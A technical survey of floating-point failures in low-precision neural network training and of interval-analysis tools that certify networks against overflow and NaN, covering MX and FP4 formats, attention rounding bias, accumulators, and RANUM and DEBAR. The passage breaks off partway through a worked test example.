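Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, give the usual rule for the MX scale:

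X = 2^(⌊log2 m⌋ − e).

Here m is the largest magnitude in the block, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, and e is the exponent of the format's largest value, which is 2 for E2M1 and 8 for E4M3. The table applies the rule to four values in a block, first when 0.5 is the largest value and then when the block also contains an outlier of 24.

| Original value | E2M1, no outlier | E2M1, with outlier | E4M3, with outlier |
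|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.3125 |
| 0.2 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.102 |

In E2M1, the outlier raises the scale from 1/8 to 4. Dividing 0.5 by this scale gives 0.125, which rounds to 0 because the smallest positive E2M1 value is 0.5. Every other number in the block with a magnitude of 1 or less also becomes 0. E4M3 has enough exponent bits to keep these small values. With per-tensor scaling, one outlier would affect the whole array instead of a single block.

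Finding the largest value takes an extra pass over the data, so a program may instead reuse a scale estimated from past data. Suppose the largest past value was 100 and the scale maps 100 to 448, the E4M3 maximum. A new value of 150 then becomes 672. With saturation, the program stores 448, which converts back to 100, a third too low. Without saturation, it stores NaN. Engineers can leave headroom by mapping 100 to 224, which allows new values up to 200 but makes more small values underflow. Values above 200 still overflow, so ruling out overflow requires a proof that no value exceeds 200.

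Even a scale computed from the current block can cause clipping. The MX scale is a power of two, so in E4M3 the block's largest magnitude after scaling can be anywhere from 256 up to 512, but the format's maximum is 448.

### Failures in 8-bit and 4-bit training

Su and colleagues traced some failures of 8-bit training partly to this clipping. They trained nearly a thousand language models with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, mostly in simulated 6-bit and 8-bit MX formats. All the bfloat16 runs converged, but in the MX formats the loss of some models, mainly larger ones trained for longer, rose sharply and never recovered.

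To find the cause, the researchers trained a small network twice from the same starting weights, once in float32 and once in an 8-bit MX format, and compared the gradients. The error in the 8-bit gradients grew during training, and the loss tended to diverge once the error was about twice as large as the gradient.

Part of the error came from the weights that normalisation layers use to rescale their outputs. These weights tend to cluster, and one example block begins 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885, 0.904. The rule gives a scale of 2^-9 (the paper prints 2^-8), so all five values land above 448 and convert back to 0.875, and the block loses the differences between its weights. About 1 percent of activations in the small network also ended up at the top of the range.

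Clipping was only part of the cause. In a run that diverged at about step 5,090, raising the shared exponent by one, which lets the format represent larger values, did not prevent the divergence. Leaving the normalisation weights unconverted only delayed it. Restricting MX formats to the forward pass at step 4,500 prevented it, but at step 5,080 even a full switch to float32 only delayed it.

The 8-bit language models stayed stable in training when either the activations and normalisation layers were left in bfloat16 or the 8-bit format was used only in the forward pass. With E4M3 weights and bfloat16 activations, the final loss was within 0.002 of the bfloat16 baseline at all seven model sizes reported. Training was also stable with E5M2 weights, which have more range and less precision, but the loss was about 0.11 higher in the three smallest models.

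Outliers can also appear suddenly during training. *MXNorm* (2026) describes a method that saves computation by reusing block scales to estimate the root mean square in a normalisation layer. When one version was used to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the loss jumped at the same step that an outlier appeared in the activations. A version that averaged the block maxima differently had fewer such jumps in smaller tests.

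The calculation of weight gradients seems to be the most fragile part of 4-bit training. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.1-8B in which converting this calculation to 4 bits did more harm than converting the forward pass or the gradients of activations. The only remedy tested that restored stability was a Hadamard rotation, which multiplies each block by a fixed matrix of positive and negative entries of equal size. This spreads an outlier over its block, so (24, 0, 0, 0) becomes (12, 12, 12, 12). In a block of 32, a lone outlier shrinks by a factor of about 5.7. Rotating both inputs of a matrix product leaves the product unchanged in exact arithmetic. The paper warns that the recipe may not carry over to other models or to fine-tuning.

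The largest 4-bit training run among these studies used NVFP4, NVIDIA's block format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with loss and test accuracy close to those of an 8-bit baseline. The recipe combined randomised Hadamard rotations with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, and kept some layers in higher precision. The MXFP4 experiments favoured a non-random rotation. Because the two studies used different formats and models, they do not show whether randomising the rotation helps in general.

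### Attention in bfloat16

Training can also fail when every value is well within range. For more than two years, users reported that the loss of GPT-2 models could explode after several thousand steps in bfloat16 with flash attention, an algorithm that computes attention in blocks to save memory. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure and switched one calculation after another to float32. They traced the failure to a single layer, then to a few of its attention heads, and finally to the weighted sum that forms the attention output.

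The rounding errors in that sum were biased. When several positions share the highest score, the shifted softmax gives each of them an exponential of exactly 1, so the program adds their values without scaling them down. In the affected entries, most of these values were negative, and the sums tended to round away from zero. In one addition, the exact result was about −4.704 and bfloat16 stored −4.719. These errors pushed the weights in nearly the same direction at every step, so they accumulated instead of cancelling, until the loss exploded.

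When several entries in a row share the maximum, the remedy is to subtract a number larger than the maximum, so that every exponential is below 1. If the maximum is positive, for example, the program subtracts at least twice the maximum. Like the usual shift, this does not change the result in exact arithmetic. With the change, training stayed stable for 600,000 steps on a small GPT-2 model with two different optimisers, and for 100,000 steps on a medium one. Qiu and Yao did not test larger or newer architectures.

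This remedy for rounding brings back a risk of underflow. If the maximum score in a row were 20 and a program subtracted twice that, 40, from every score, the largest exponential would be exp(−20), which rounds to 0 when stored in float16. Every weight in the row would then be 0/0. With bfloat16, this happens only at much higher scores.

Bfloat16 errors can also be confined to a few inputs. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) compares a gradient-based estimate in bfloat16 and float32. The median ratio between the two was 1.00, but the bfloat16 estimate was more than ten times too large on 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the text sequences, so a test on a few dozen sequences could easily have missed the problem. In four sequences examined closely, the bfloat16 estimate was between 7.7 and 1,211 times the float32 value. Running the backward pass of the lower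 layers in float32 reduced these ratios to between 1.03 and 2.48.

### Float16 in reinforcement learning

Several recent studies favour float16 over bfloat16 for training language models with reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Both use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which biases the gradients.

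Qi and colleagues blamed this mismatch on the low precision of bfloat16. They found it about 24 times smaller in float16 when measured over whole answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it already solved 20 to 80 percent of the time. With a standard algorithm in bfloat16, accuracy peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. The best bfloat16 method that corrected for the mismatch reached 95 percent, and float16 reached 99 percent. Before this training, the model scored about the same on test problems in either format.

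Two later papers also report a smaller mismatch with float16. In *Relax* (2026), float16 cut the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016 on a 4-billion-parameter model. Rewards became positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but final rewards were similar. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more stable training as well.

Researchers disagree about whether float16 prevents collapse. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), float16 training collapsed much as bfloat16 training had, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule stabilised it. Nazemi and colleagues saw bfloat16 collapse only when certain compiler optimisations were enabled in vLLM, the program that generated the answers. Turning them off prevented the collapse and lengthened each step by less than 2 percent.

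Nazemi and colleagues also made the two programs agree to the last bit, and training in float16 still took fewer iterations. They attribute this to bfloat16 weights getting stuck. The training program keeps a float32 copy of each weight, updates that copy, and rounds it to 16 bits for use. For a typical weight of 0.025, the float32 copy has to change by about 6.1 × 10^-5 before the bfloat16 value changes, compared with 7.6 × 10^-6 for float16. One update changes the copy by only about 10^-6. After four updates, 9.21 percent of the float16 weights had changed, compared with 1.16 percent of the bfloat16 weights.

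Stochastic rounding closed this gap. If the float32 copy lies a quarter of the way from one bfloat16 number up to the next, the program rounds up with a probability of one quarter, so small updates are preserved on average. On these maths problems, three models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters then learned as fast in bfloat16 as in float16, which has a narrower range. Doubling the learning rate also worked, but at high reward levels the model drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point.

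### Wide accumulators

Networks that store weights and activations in 8 or 16 bits usually sum the products of the two in a wider format. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*: most specialised hardware offers wide accumulators with little or no overhead, and narrow accumulators risk overflow and large rounding errors. For example, rounding stops a running total of ones at 16 in E4M3 and at 2,048 in float16.

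A float32 accumulator practically rules out overflow inside a dot product of finite float16 numbers. Each product is at most 65,504², or about 4.3 × 10^9, so it would take more than 10^28 products to overflow the accumulator. The total can still overflow if the program then converts it back to float16. With bfloat16 inputs, the accumulator itself can overflow, since a single product of two large bfloat16 numbers can exceed the float32 range.

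Programs also keep other sensitive operations in float32. In their experiments, Nazemi and colleagues used float32 for attention accumulation, RMSNorm, log-softmax, the optimiser's stored values and summing gradients across machines. Matrix multiplications took 16-bit inputs, and residual additions ran in 16 bits. If the 16-bit format is float16, residual additions can still overflow, as they did in some T5 models.

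### Recomputing only the sensitive sums

Most dot products may not need wide accumulation, and El arar and colleagues derived a rule for choosing the ones that do. The relative error of a dot product grows with its condition number, which is the sum of the magnitudes of the products divided by the magnitude of their sum. The condition number is 1 for 100 + 99 but 199 for 100 − 99, where cancellation leaves a small result with the rounding errors of large numbers. The activation function can then enlarge or shrink the error. With ReLU, for instance, an error in a negative sum has no effect unless it makes the sum positive.

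One algorithm first computes a whole layer with a low-precision accumulator. It uses the results to estimate how sensitive each output is, and recomputes an output in higher precision if the estimate exceeds a threshold. To save time, it replaces the sum of magnitudes in the estimate with a constant, because that sum varies much less than the final result. The estimate can therefore be wrong, and researchers found a few outputs that stayed in low precision although they needed recomputing.

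The simulated tests used networks with 3, 5 and 8 layers, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The low precision was E4M3 and the high precision was float16. With ReLU, the method matched the accuracy of full float16 accumulation while recomputing about 20 percent of the dot products. If E4M3 arithmetic needs half the resources of float16, this saves about 30 percent compared with full float16 accumulation. With tanh, the method recomputed about 30 percent of the dot products, which saved 20 percent under the same assumption. It was more accurate than E4M3 alone but did not reach float16 accuracy.

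Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, extended this idea to transformers. LAMP stands for "look-ahead mixed precision": the method chooses which results to recompute by how strongly the next operation will magnify their errors. For attention scores, the next operation is softmax. If score yj receives probability zj, LAMP recomputes it when

2 zj (1 − zj) |yj| > τ,

where τ is a threshold set by the engineer. With τ = 0.1, a score of 10 with a probability of 0.5 gives 5, so LAMP recomputes it. With a probability of 0.999 the same score gives about 0.02, and LAMP leaves it alone, because small errors hardly change an attention weight that is already close to 1.

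The researchers tested LAMP on GPT-2 XL with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They compared the predicted probabilities with those of a float32 version using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Recomputing 0.3 percent of the scores cut the divergence by a factor of 12, recomputing 1.6 percent by a factor of 83, and recomputing 7.6 percent by a factor of 385. Recomputing randomly chosen scores had no effect. The researchers simulated low precision with eight exponent bits, as in float32, to exclude overflow from the tests.

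LAMP needs all the probabilities in a row at once, which uses too much memory for long texts. *LampAttention* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to flash attention. The new version accumulates scores in E4M3, then recomputes small blocks in 16 bits if they might contain a new maximum or if their errors could noticeably shift the probabilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 75.6 percent with E4M3 alone to 83.6 percent, compared with 83.4 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Gemma 3 12B improved from 36.2 to 59.0 percent, still far below its 32-bit score of 76.5. Current chips cannot accumulate in 8 bits this way, so the researchers simulated the arithmetic and could not measure any gain in speed.

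Loss scaling, block scaling and selective recomputation can reduce numerical failures on tested data, but they don't guarantee that values will stay in range on other inputs. A loss scale that has worked for 10,000 steps can cause an overflow on the next one, and an unfamiliar image can produce a larger activation than any seen when the scale was set.

LampAttention also has a condition that limits the scores for every input. The largest finite E4M3 value is 448, so the method requires a model that normalises its query and key vectors, whose dot product gives an attention score. A normalised vector with d entries has length at most g√d, where g is the largest weight in the normalisation layer. The dot product is therefore at most g²d, and dividing by √d, as attention does, gives a score of at most g²√d. For d = 128 this is about 11.3g², so the score stays within 448 if g is at most 6.29.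 The same limit applies to every partial sum if the program divides by √d before adding. However, this calculation assumes exact arithmetic, and at g = 6.29 it leaves no margin for rounding errors, which are large in an E4M3 accumulator. A certificate would need a smaller g or a bound on those errors. The simulation could not test the limit because it shortened only the significands of float32 numbers and kept their full range.

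## Bounding every value for all valid inputs and weights

To certify a whole network, an engineer usually calculates, for each operation in the graph, a range that contains every value the operation could receive, then checks that this range excludes the values at which the operation fails.

### What a certificate must prove

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, presented a tool called RANUM and defined the fault it looks for. Write f_n(x; w) for the value that reaches operation n when the network has input x and weights w. Operation n has a numerical defect if

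there exist an x in X and a w in W such that f_n(x; w) is in I_n.

X is the set of valid inputs and W the set of valid weights. I_n is the operation's invalid range, the inputs for which it returns infinity or NaN. A certificate has to prove the opposite for the whole graph:

for every operation n, every x in X and every w in W, f_n(x; w) is not in I_n.

A single failing pair of x and w disproves this statement, while a million successful tests leave it unproved.

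The user has to supply X, W and the invalid ranges. X often follows from the data format. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Li and colleagues let each of the 3 × 224 × 224 pixel values vary between 0 and 1. They let each weight vary between −1 and 1, because the weights of well-trained ResNet-50 models typically lie in that range. The proof doesn't cover weights outside the assumed range, so an engineer who relies on it should check that the final weights lie within it. The ranges also need to be concrete. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026), tools that analyse a program without running it either report nothing or overestimate the possible values when they have no concrete bounds.

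RANUM supports 84 types of operation and defines invalid ranges for eight of them, including those below. U_min and U_max are the smallest and largest positive numbers in the format.

| Operation | Invalid range |
|---|---|
| log(x) | x ≤ U_min |
| √x | x ≤ U_min |
| exp(x) | x ≥ ln U_max |
| 1/x | −U_min ≤ x ≤ U_min |
| y/x | −U_min ≤ x ≤ U_min, for any y |
| x^y | −U_min ≤ x ≤ U_min and y ≤ −U_min |

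Some of these ranges are deliberately strict. For example, the square root of 0 is 0, but its derivative there is infinite, which would break training.

The list also misses some overflows. It has no entry for addition, multiplication or matrix multiplication, where the infinities in T5 and Gemma 4 began. Its rule for division allows any divisor larger than U_min in magnitude, yet 10^30 divided by 10^-20 is 10^50, which overflows in float32. To prove that every value is finite, an engineer also has to check that the result of each operation stays below, in magnitude, the largest number in the deployment format, the format in which the network will run. For a sum, the check should use the total of the terms' magnitudes, because a partial sum can be larger than the final one.

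### Certifying an architecture or a trained model

If W contains a range of weights, the certificate covers every model with that architecture whose weights lie in the range. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, explains that companies that publish an architecture need this because they do not know what data their users will train it on. Developers need it because they may train for days before a defect produces a NaN, and may later retrain the model on new data, which changes the weights.

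For a trained model, W contains a single set of weights, which makes the proof easier. Suppose a unit adds 100 products of an input and a weight, and each input lies between −1 and 1. The sum can reach 100 if each weight can be anything from −1 to 1, but it cannot exceed 8 if the weights are fixed and their magnitudes add up to 8.

A defect in an architecture may also be harmless in a particular project. Li and colleagues studied 53 defects from projects on GitHub and judged that 13 needed no repair, in some cases because the project always used the same weights or test inputs.

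Users of RANUM need to check which weight ranges its analysis covers. The tool takes the ranges of most weights from the values stored in the model file and gets the rest from the user or from built-in rules. If the file contains only the starting weights, training may move them outside those ranges.

### The rules of interval analysis

Interval analysis gives every value a lower and an upper bound and works through the graph from the inputs to the outputs. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], the basic rules are:

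| Operation | Interval for the result |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a + c, b + d] |
| x − y | [a − d, b − c] |
| x × y | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| ReLU(x) | [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)] |
| exp(x) | [exp(a), exp(b)] |

The product rule needs all four products of endpoints because which ones are smallest and largest depends on the signs. If x is in [−2, 3] and y is in [4, 5], these products are −8, −10, 12 and 15, so xy is in [−10, 15]. ReLU and the exponential never decrease, so their rules need only the two endpoints.

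For each entry of a matrix product, the analysis applies the product rule to each pair of factors, then adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If an entry is the sum of n products, with inputs in [−r, r] and weights in [−m, m], then it lies in [−nmr, nmr].

Softmax needs its own rule. The probability of class j is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the other scores are as high as possible. If score i lies in [l_i, u_i], the lower bound is

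exp(l_j) / (exp(l_j) + the sum of exp(u_i) over all other classes i).

A softmax probability is smallest when its own score is at its lower bound l and every other score is at its upper bound u. It is largest when l and u are swapped. For two scores in [0, 1] and [0, 2], the first probability lies between 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

Applying the basic rules to each step of softmax gives looser bounds. The exponentials lie in [1, 2.72] and [1, 7.39], their sum lies in [2, 10.11], and the first exponential divided by the sum lies in [0.10, 1.36]. A probability cannot exceed 1, but this upper bound does because it divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, even though the same exponential appears in both.

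An analysis is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. If each interval contains every value that can occur at its point in the computation, and no interval overlaps an invalid range, the network has no defect of the listed kinds. An overlap indicates only a possible defect, because the interval may include values that the network never produces.

### An example with two inputs

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a small classifier that has two inputs and two classes. It multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights, adds biases and applies softmax. Its loss then uses log p and log(1 − p) for each probability p. Every input, weight and bias can be anything from −10 to 10, and the analysis proceeds as follows:

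1. Each product of an input and a weight lies in [−100, 100].
2. Each entry of the matrix product adds two of these, so it lies in [−200, 200].
3. Adding the bias gives [−210, 210].
4. Softmax gives [0, 1] in float32, and so does 1 − p.
5. Both logarithms can therefore receive 0, and RANUM flags them.

In exact arithmetic, the smallest probability here is about 4 × 10^-183, which has a finite logarithm, but in float32 it underflows to 0. RANUM later found weights and an input that make both logarithms fail, so the warnings are correct in this case.

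RANUM does not flag the softmax itself, although exp(210) is far beyond the float32 limit. Its softmax rule is valid for a program that subtracts the largest score first. RANUM would miss the overflow in a program that used the direct formula. The engineer therefore has to check how the real program implements each operation that the tool treats as a single step.

### DEBAR

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presented DEBAR, the first tool to analyse architectures for numerical bugs without running them. Large arrays were the main obstacle. Keeping a separate interval for each entry gives tight bounds, but the analysis then ran past its 30-minute limit on 33 of 57 architectures. Using one interval for the whole array is faster but less precise. If the four entries of an array lie in [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] and [−1, 0], the shared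 interval is [−1, 2], so a square root applied only to the third entry would cause a false warning.

DEBAR uses tensor partitioning, which starts with one interval for the whole array and gives parts of the array separate intervals when the program treats them differently, for example when it cuts the array in two. DEBAR was just as accurate as the entry-by-entry analysis, and much faster, on the 24 architectures for which that analysis finished.

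DEBAR also records linear equations between values (affine relations). In a simplified version of Zhang's example, x lies in [0, 1], and the program sets y = x + 1 and then computes log(2 − y + x). Intervals alone put y in [1, 2], 2 − y in [0, 1] and the logarithm's argument in [0, 2], which triggers a warning because it includes 0. With the equation y = x + 1, the argument simplifies to 1, so the logarithm is safe. DEBAR handles ReLU in a similar way, using the identity ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a.

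DEBAR found all the known bugs in nine architectures without false warnings, taking 1.7 to 2.3 seconds per architecture. On 48 architectures from a collection of TensorFlow research projects, it gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct. The largest graph had more than 208,000 operations, and the slowest analysis took 135 seconds. The researchers confirmed 204 of the correct warnings by making the operation fail, 52 from developers' repairs and 43 by reasoning about the graph.

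These 299 warnings probably come from far fewer separate mistakes. One architecture accounts for 202 of them, and a single mistake, such as forgetting to normalise an input, can affect many operations.

Both of DEBAR's techniques helped. Without the equations, the number of false warnings rose from 230 to 641, and with one interval per array it rose to 426. Zhang traced the remaining 230 to these causes:

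- 116 came from operations that select entries by an index unknown in advance, so DEBAR had to merge the intervals of all the entries they might select.
- 50 came from loops in recurrent networks, for which DEBAR used a cruder method.
- 15 came from non-linear operations, which the equations cannot describe.
- 48 involved both unknown indices and non-linear operations.
- One came from an array whose shape TensorFlow failed to determine.

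Zhang reports an accuracy of 93.0 percent, but this figure includes 2,760 operations that DEBAR correctly left unflagged. About four in ten warnings for a real architecture are likely to be false. Zhang does not report missed defects, reasoning that the method has none by design. This holds only if the list of invalid ranges is complete and the computed bounds are correct.

### RANUM's detection step

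DEBAR can analyse only static graphs, in which the sequence of operations is fixed in advance. PyTorch programs often have dynamic graphs, where a computed value may determine how many times a loop runs or which part of an array the program reads. If the analysis bounds a loop counter to the interval [3, 5], it cannot determine when the loop ends.

RANUM gives such values a separate interval for each entry and uses coarse intervals elsewhere. To find them, it starts from the operations that need exact information, such as loops, slices and reshapes, and marks everything in the graph that feeds their control inputs, back to the network's inputs and constants. On the 63 programs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, this removed all uncertainty about loops and indices. In theory, the analysis of a loop might never finish, but this did not happen on the benchmark.

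Unlike DEBAR, RANUM records no equations between values. Zhang explains that plain intervals are easy to differentiate, so RANUM can calculate how a change in one bound affects another, which it needs to generate repairs and failing tests. Leaving out the equations loses some precision. RANUM reads graphs in ONNX, a common exchange format, and these graphs sometimes contain x × x instead of a squaring operation. For x in [−1, 1], a rule for squares gives [0, 1], but the product rule gives [−1, 1]. If the program then takes the logarithm of x² + 0.5, the second interval causes a false warning because it allows the sum to be negative.

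The 63 benchmark programs contain 79 known defects. RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48, and both tools took less than 3 seconds per case. DEBAR's results come from an earlier paper and DEBAR's own repository, according to *RANUM*, the tool's code repository (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The defects that only RANUM found were in PyTorch programs with dynamic graphs, so RANUM's advantage on this benchmark comes from handling more kinds of program. Its bounds can be looser than DEBAR's.

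The comparison also measures only missed defects. Every program in the benchmark has at least one defect, and a tool that flagged every operation would also have found all 79.

### Newer tools

Some newer tools look for failures instead of proving that none exist. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, trained small models to predict whether increasing or decreasing the input to an unstable function would make the function fail. Their tool uses these predictions to search for failing inputs. It covers 61 functions and found all 79 benchmark defects and 13 new ones in 15 programs from GitHub. Such a search can miss failures, so it cannot certify that a program has none.

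However, it can find errors that RANUM's definition excludes. In one example, PyTorch's cosine similarity function replaced a vector length of about 9.2 × 10^-9 with the function's minimum of 10^-8 and returned 0.84 instead of 0.91. Both numbers are finite, so a certificate of finiteness would not rule out this error.

General software verifiers aim to prove properties of a program by analysing the floating-point arithmetic in its code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the pieces and an incorrect one on 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

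### Why the bounds grow

Interval analysis is fast enough for large networks, but its bounds can grow with every layer. For example, a network might be a stack of layers in which each unit has 4,608 inputs, as in a convolution that reads a 3 × 3 patch from 512 channels. The network's inputs lie in [0, 1], each weight lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU follows each layer, with no biases or normalisation.

The upper bound is 4,608 after one layer and grows 4,608-fold with each additional layer. After two layers it is about 21 million, far beyond the float16 limit. After ten layers it is about 4 × 10^36, and after eleven it is about 2 × 10^40, which exceeds the float32 limit of 3.4 × 10^38.

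In a typical network, activations stay far smaller because the weights are usually much smaller than 1 and have different signs, so their contributions largely cancel. A common rule for choosing starting weights gives them a standard deviation of √(2/n) for n inputs, or about 0.02 here, which keeps the activations about the same size from layer to layer.

The interval analysis is still exact in this example. W includes the case where every weight equals 1, and if every input also equals 1, the values grow 4,608-fold per layer. The overflow is therefore a defect under the definition, and it results from the user's choice of W. A more useful W would limit the sum of the magnitudes of each unit's weights. If that sum were at most 10, the bound would grow at most tenfold per layer, and it would take 39 layers to exceed the float32 limit.

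Fixing the weights also helps but does not solve the problem. With random weights of standard deviation 0.02, each unit's positive weights add up to about 38, so the bound grows about 38-fold per layer and passes the float32 limit at the 25th layer. This time the bound is loose, because all the units in a layer share the same inputs, and reaching the bound would require each unit to receive its own worst-case input at the same time.

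### Bounds that keep track of relations

Interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule puts x − x in [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

The effect is severe in normalisation layers. For a vector of 4,096 entries, the output of RMSNorm can never exceed √4,096 = 64 before the layer applies its own weights, because a large entry also makes the mean of the squares large. The basic rules ignore this link. If the entries lie in [−100, 100], the rules take the mean of the squares to be as low as 0, so with ε = 10^-5 the divisor, √(mean of the squares + ε), can be as small as 0.0032 and the output as large as about 31,600. A tool needs a special rule for normalisation, like the one for softmax, to obtain the bound of 64.

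DEBAR's equations restore some of the connections, and many verifiers of trained networks go further by using linear inequalities. Take y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis puts the two terms in [0, 2] and [0, 1], and therefore y in [−1, 2]. A linear method reasons differently:

- x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1.
- On this range, ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its endpoints.
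- So y is at most (x + 1) − x = 1, and at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0.

The result, [0, 1], is exact.

Splitting the input range and analysing each part separately also tightens the bounds. In the same example, splitting at x = 0 gives [0, 1] for the left half and [0, 2] for the right half, so y lies in [0, 2] overall. Smaller pieces give better bounds, but the number of pieces quickly becomes unmanageable. A ResNet-50 input image has 150,528 values, and halving the range of each one would produce 2^150,528 cases.

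According to Manino and colleagues, the most effective verifiers combine linear bounds with selective splitting and can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties. These methods suit trained models better than architectures, because when the weights vary as well as the inputs, their products are no longer linear and the bounds become looser.

### Whether intervals are too weak in principle

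The examples so far might suggest that intervals can certify only crude networks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that there is no such limit in principle. Let f be any function of d real inputs, and let f̂ be the same function with its results rounded to floating-point numbers. A floating-point network then exists for which, on every box B of inputs between −1 and 1, interval analysis returns exactly

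[the minimum of f̂ on B, the maximum of f̂ on B].

In a box, each input has its own interval. The theorem covers float16, bfloat16 and float32, and most common activations, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh, provided the program rounds the activations' results correctly. Earlier theorems for real-number networks gave only an approximation, and only for continuous functions.

An exact result is possible because there are finitely many floating-point inputs. For each box, the proof builds a small network that returns a fixed value inside the box and 0 outside it, and interval analysis of this network is also exact. The proof combines these networks to mark the inputs for which f̂ reaches a given value, then adds up the steps from one value to the next. The intermediate layers contain no infinities.

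The resulting network could be enormous. A single float16 input can take 30,721 values between −1 and 1, which form about 472 million intervals, and the construction may need a small network for each interval. With two inputs, it may need one for every pair of intervals.

The theorem shows that an accurate network can have tight interval bounds, which gives practitioners some reason to train networks with such bounds in mind. It does not tighten the bounds of an existing network or provide a practical way to train a better one. It also concerns a single set of weights, so it does not help certify an architecture for all valid weights.

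Actual networks are far from this ideal. Hwang and colleagues note that the best classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, exceed 99 percent accuracy, while the best ones with proofs of robustness stay below 63 percent. Those proofs must show that small changes to an image never change the predicted class, which requires tight bounds. Proving that values stay finite is often easier. If a network's values never exceed 100, a bound of 100,000 is of little use for analysing its decisions, but it is enough to rule out overflow in float32.

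### Rounding in the analysis itself

Calculating the bounds also introduces rounding errors. The standard precaution is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval still contains the exact result. Li and colleagues prove their rules sound for real numbers but calculate the bounds in PyTorch, and their published rules don't round outward in this way. Zhang also defines DEBAR's intervals over the real numbers, and DEBAR calculates them in NumPy. Both libraries normally round to the nearest floating-point number, so a computed upper bound can be slightly too low.

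The resulting error is usually small. For a sum of 4,608 products in float32, it is at most about 0.03 percent of the sum of the products' magnitudes. The error makes no difference if a bound is a thousand times smaller than the overflow limit. It can matter when large numbers cancel and the program then divides by the result or takes its logarithm.

Outward rounding alone would not make the tools sound for a real program. It guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, but the deployed network also rounds, and its value can fall outside that interval. For example, suppose the two-input classifier from before has smaller ranges, with inputs and biases in [−1, 1] and weights in [−4.5, 4.5]. The scores then lie in [−10, 10], and the exact value of 1 − p is at least 1/(1 + e^20), or about 2 × 10^-9. This is far above U_min, so an analysis in exact arithmetic would certify that the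 logarithm of 1 − p stays in range. In float32, however, a probability of 1 − 2 × 10^-9 rounds to 1, so the program computes 1 − p as 0 and its logarithm as minus infinity.

An analysis in float64 would make the same mistake, even with outward rounding, because float64 can represent the difference between p and 1. An analysis in float32 would find the defect because it rounds as the program does, so its upper bound for p would also round to 1.

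Hwang and colleagues calculate each interval bound with the network's own operations, rounded to nearest. This is sound because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers: if x ≤ y, then the rounded x is at most the rounded y. The guarantee holds only for a program that uses the same number format and adds in the same order. For example, if a program computes 2^24 + t − 2^24 − 3 in float32, from left to right, for t between 3 and 4, both bounds are 1, so dividing by the result looks safe. But if the program cancels the two 2^24 terms before adding t, it computes t − 3 and divides by zero at t = 3.

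To cover every order of addition, the analysis must widen each interval by the largest rounding error the program could make. This also loosens the bounds, and the extra width grows with the number of terms in each sum.

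## Confirming a suspected failure and repairing it

An operation that interval analysis flags may be harmless. The computed bounds can include values that the network never produces, and even if some valid weights would make the operation fail, training may never produce them. Before changing the network, an engineer can look for a test that makes the operation fail. Such a test proves that the defect is real and can be rerun to check the repair.

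### What a confirming test contains

Li and colleagues distinguish unit tests from system tests. A unit test consists of an input and a set of weights that together make the operation fail, but training might never produce those weights. A system test consists of a training example and an input. Training the network on the example produces weights that make it fail on the input.

RANUM generates both for the two-input classifier from the previous section, whose loss uses log p and log(1 − p). In the unit test, the input is (10, −10) and the weights and biases give the scores

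5x1 − 5x2 + 0.9 = 100.9 and −5x1 + 5x2 − 0.9 = −100.9.

In float32, softmax returns exactly 1 and 0, so the program takes the logarithm of 0 twice, once when computing log p for the second output and once when computing log(1 − p) for the first.

For the system test, the weights start at −0.1 and 0.1 and the biases at 0. The training example is (5.635, −5.635), labelled as the first class, and the learning rate is 1. A single training step then works as follows:

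1. The scores are −1.127 and 1.127, so softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.095.
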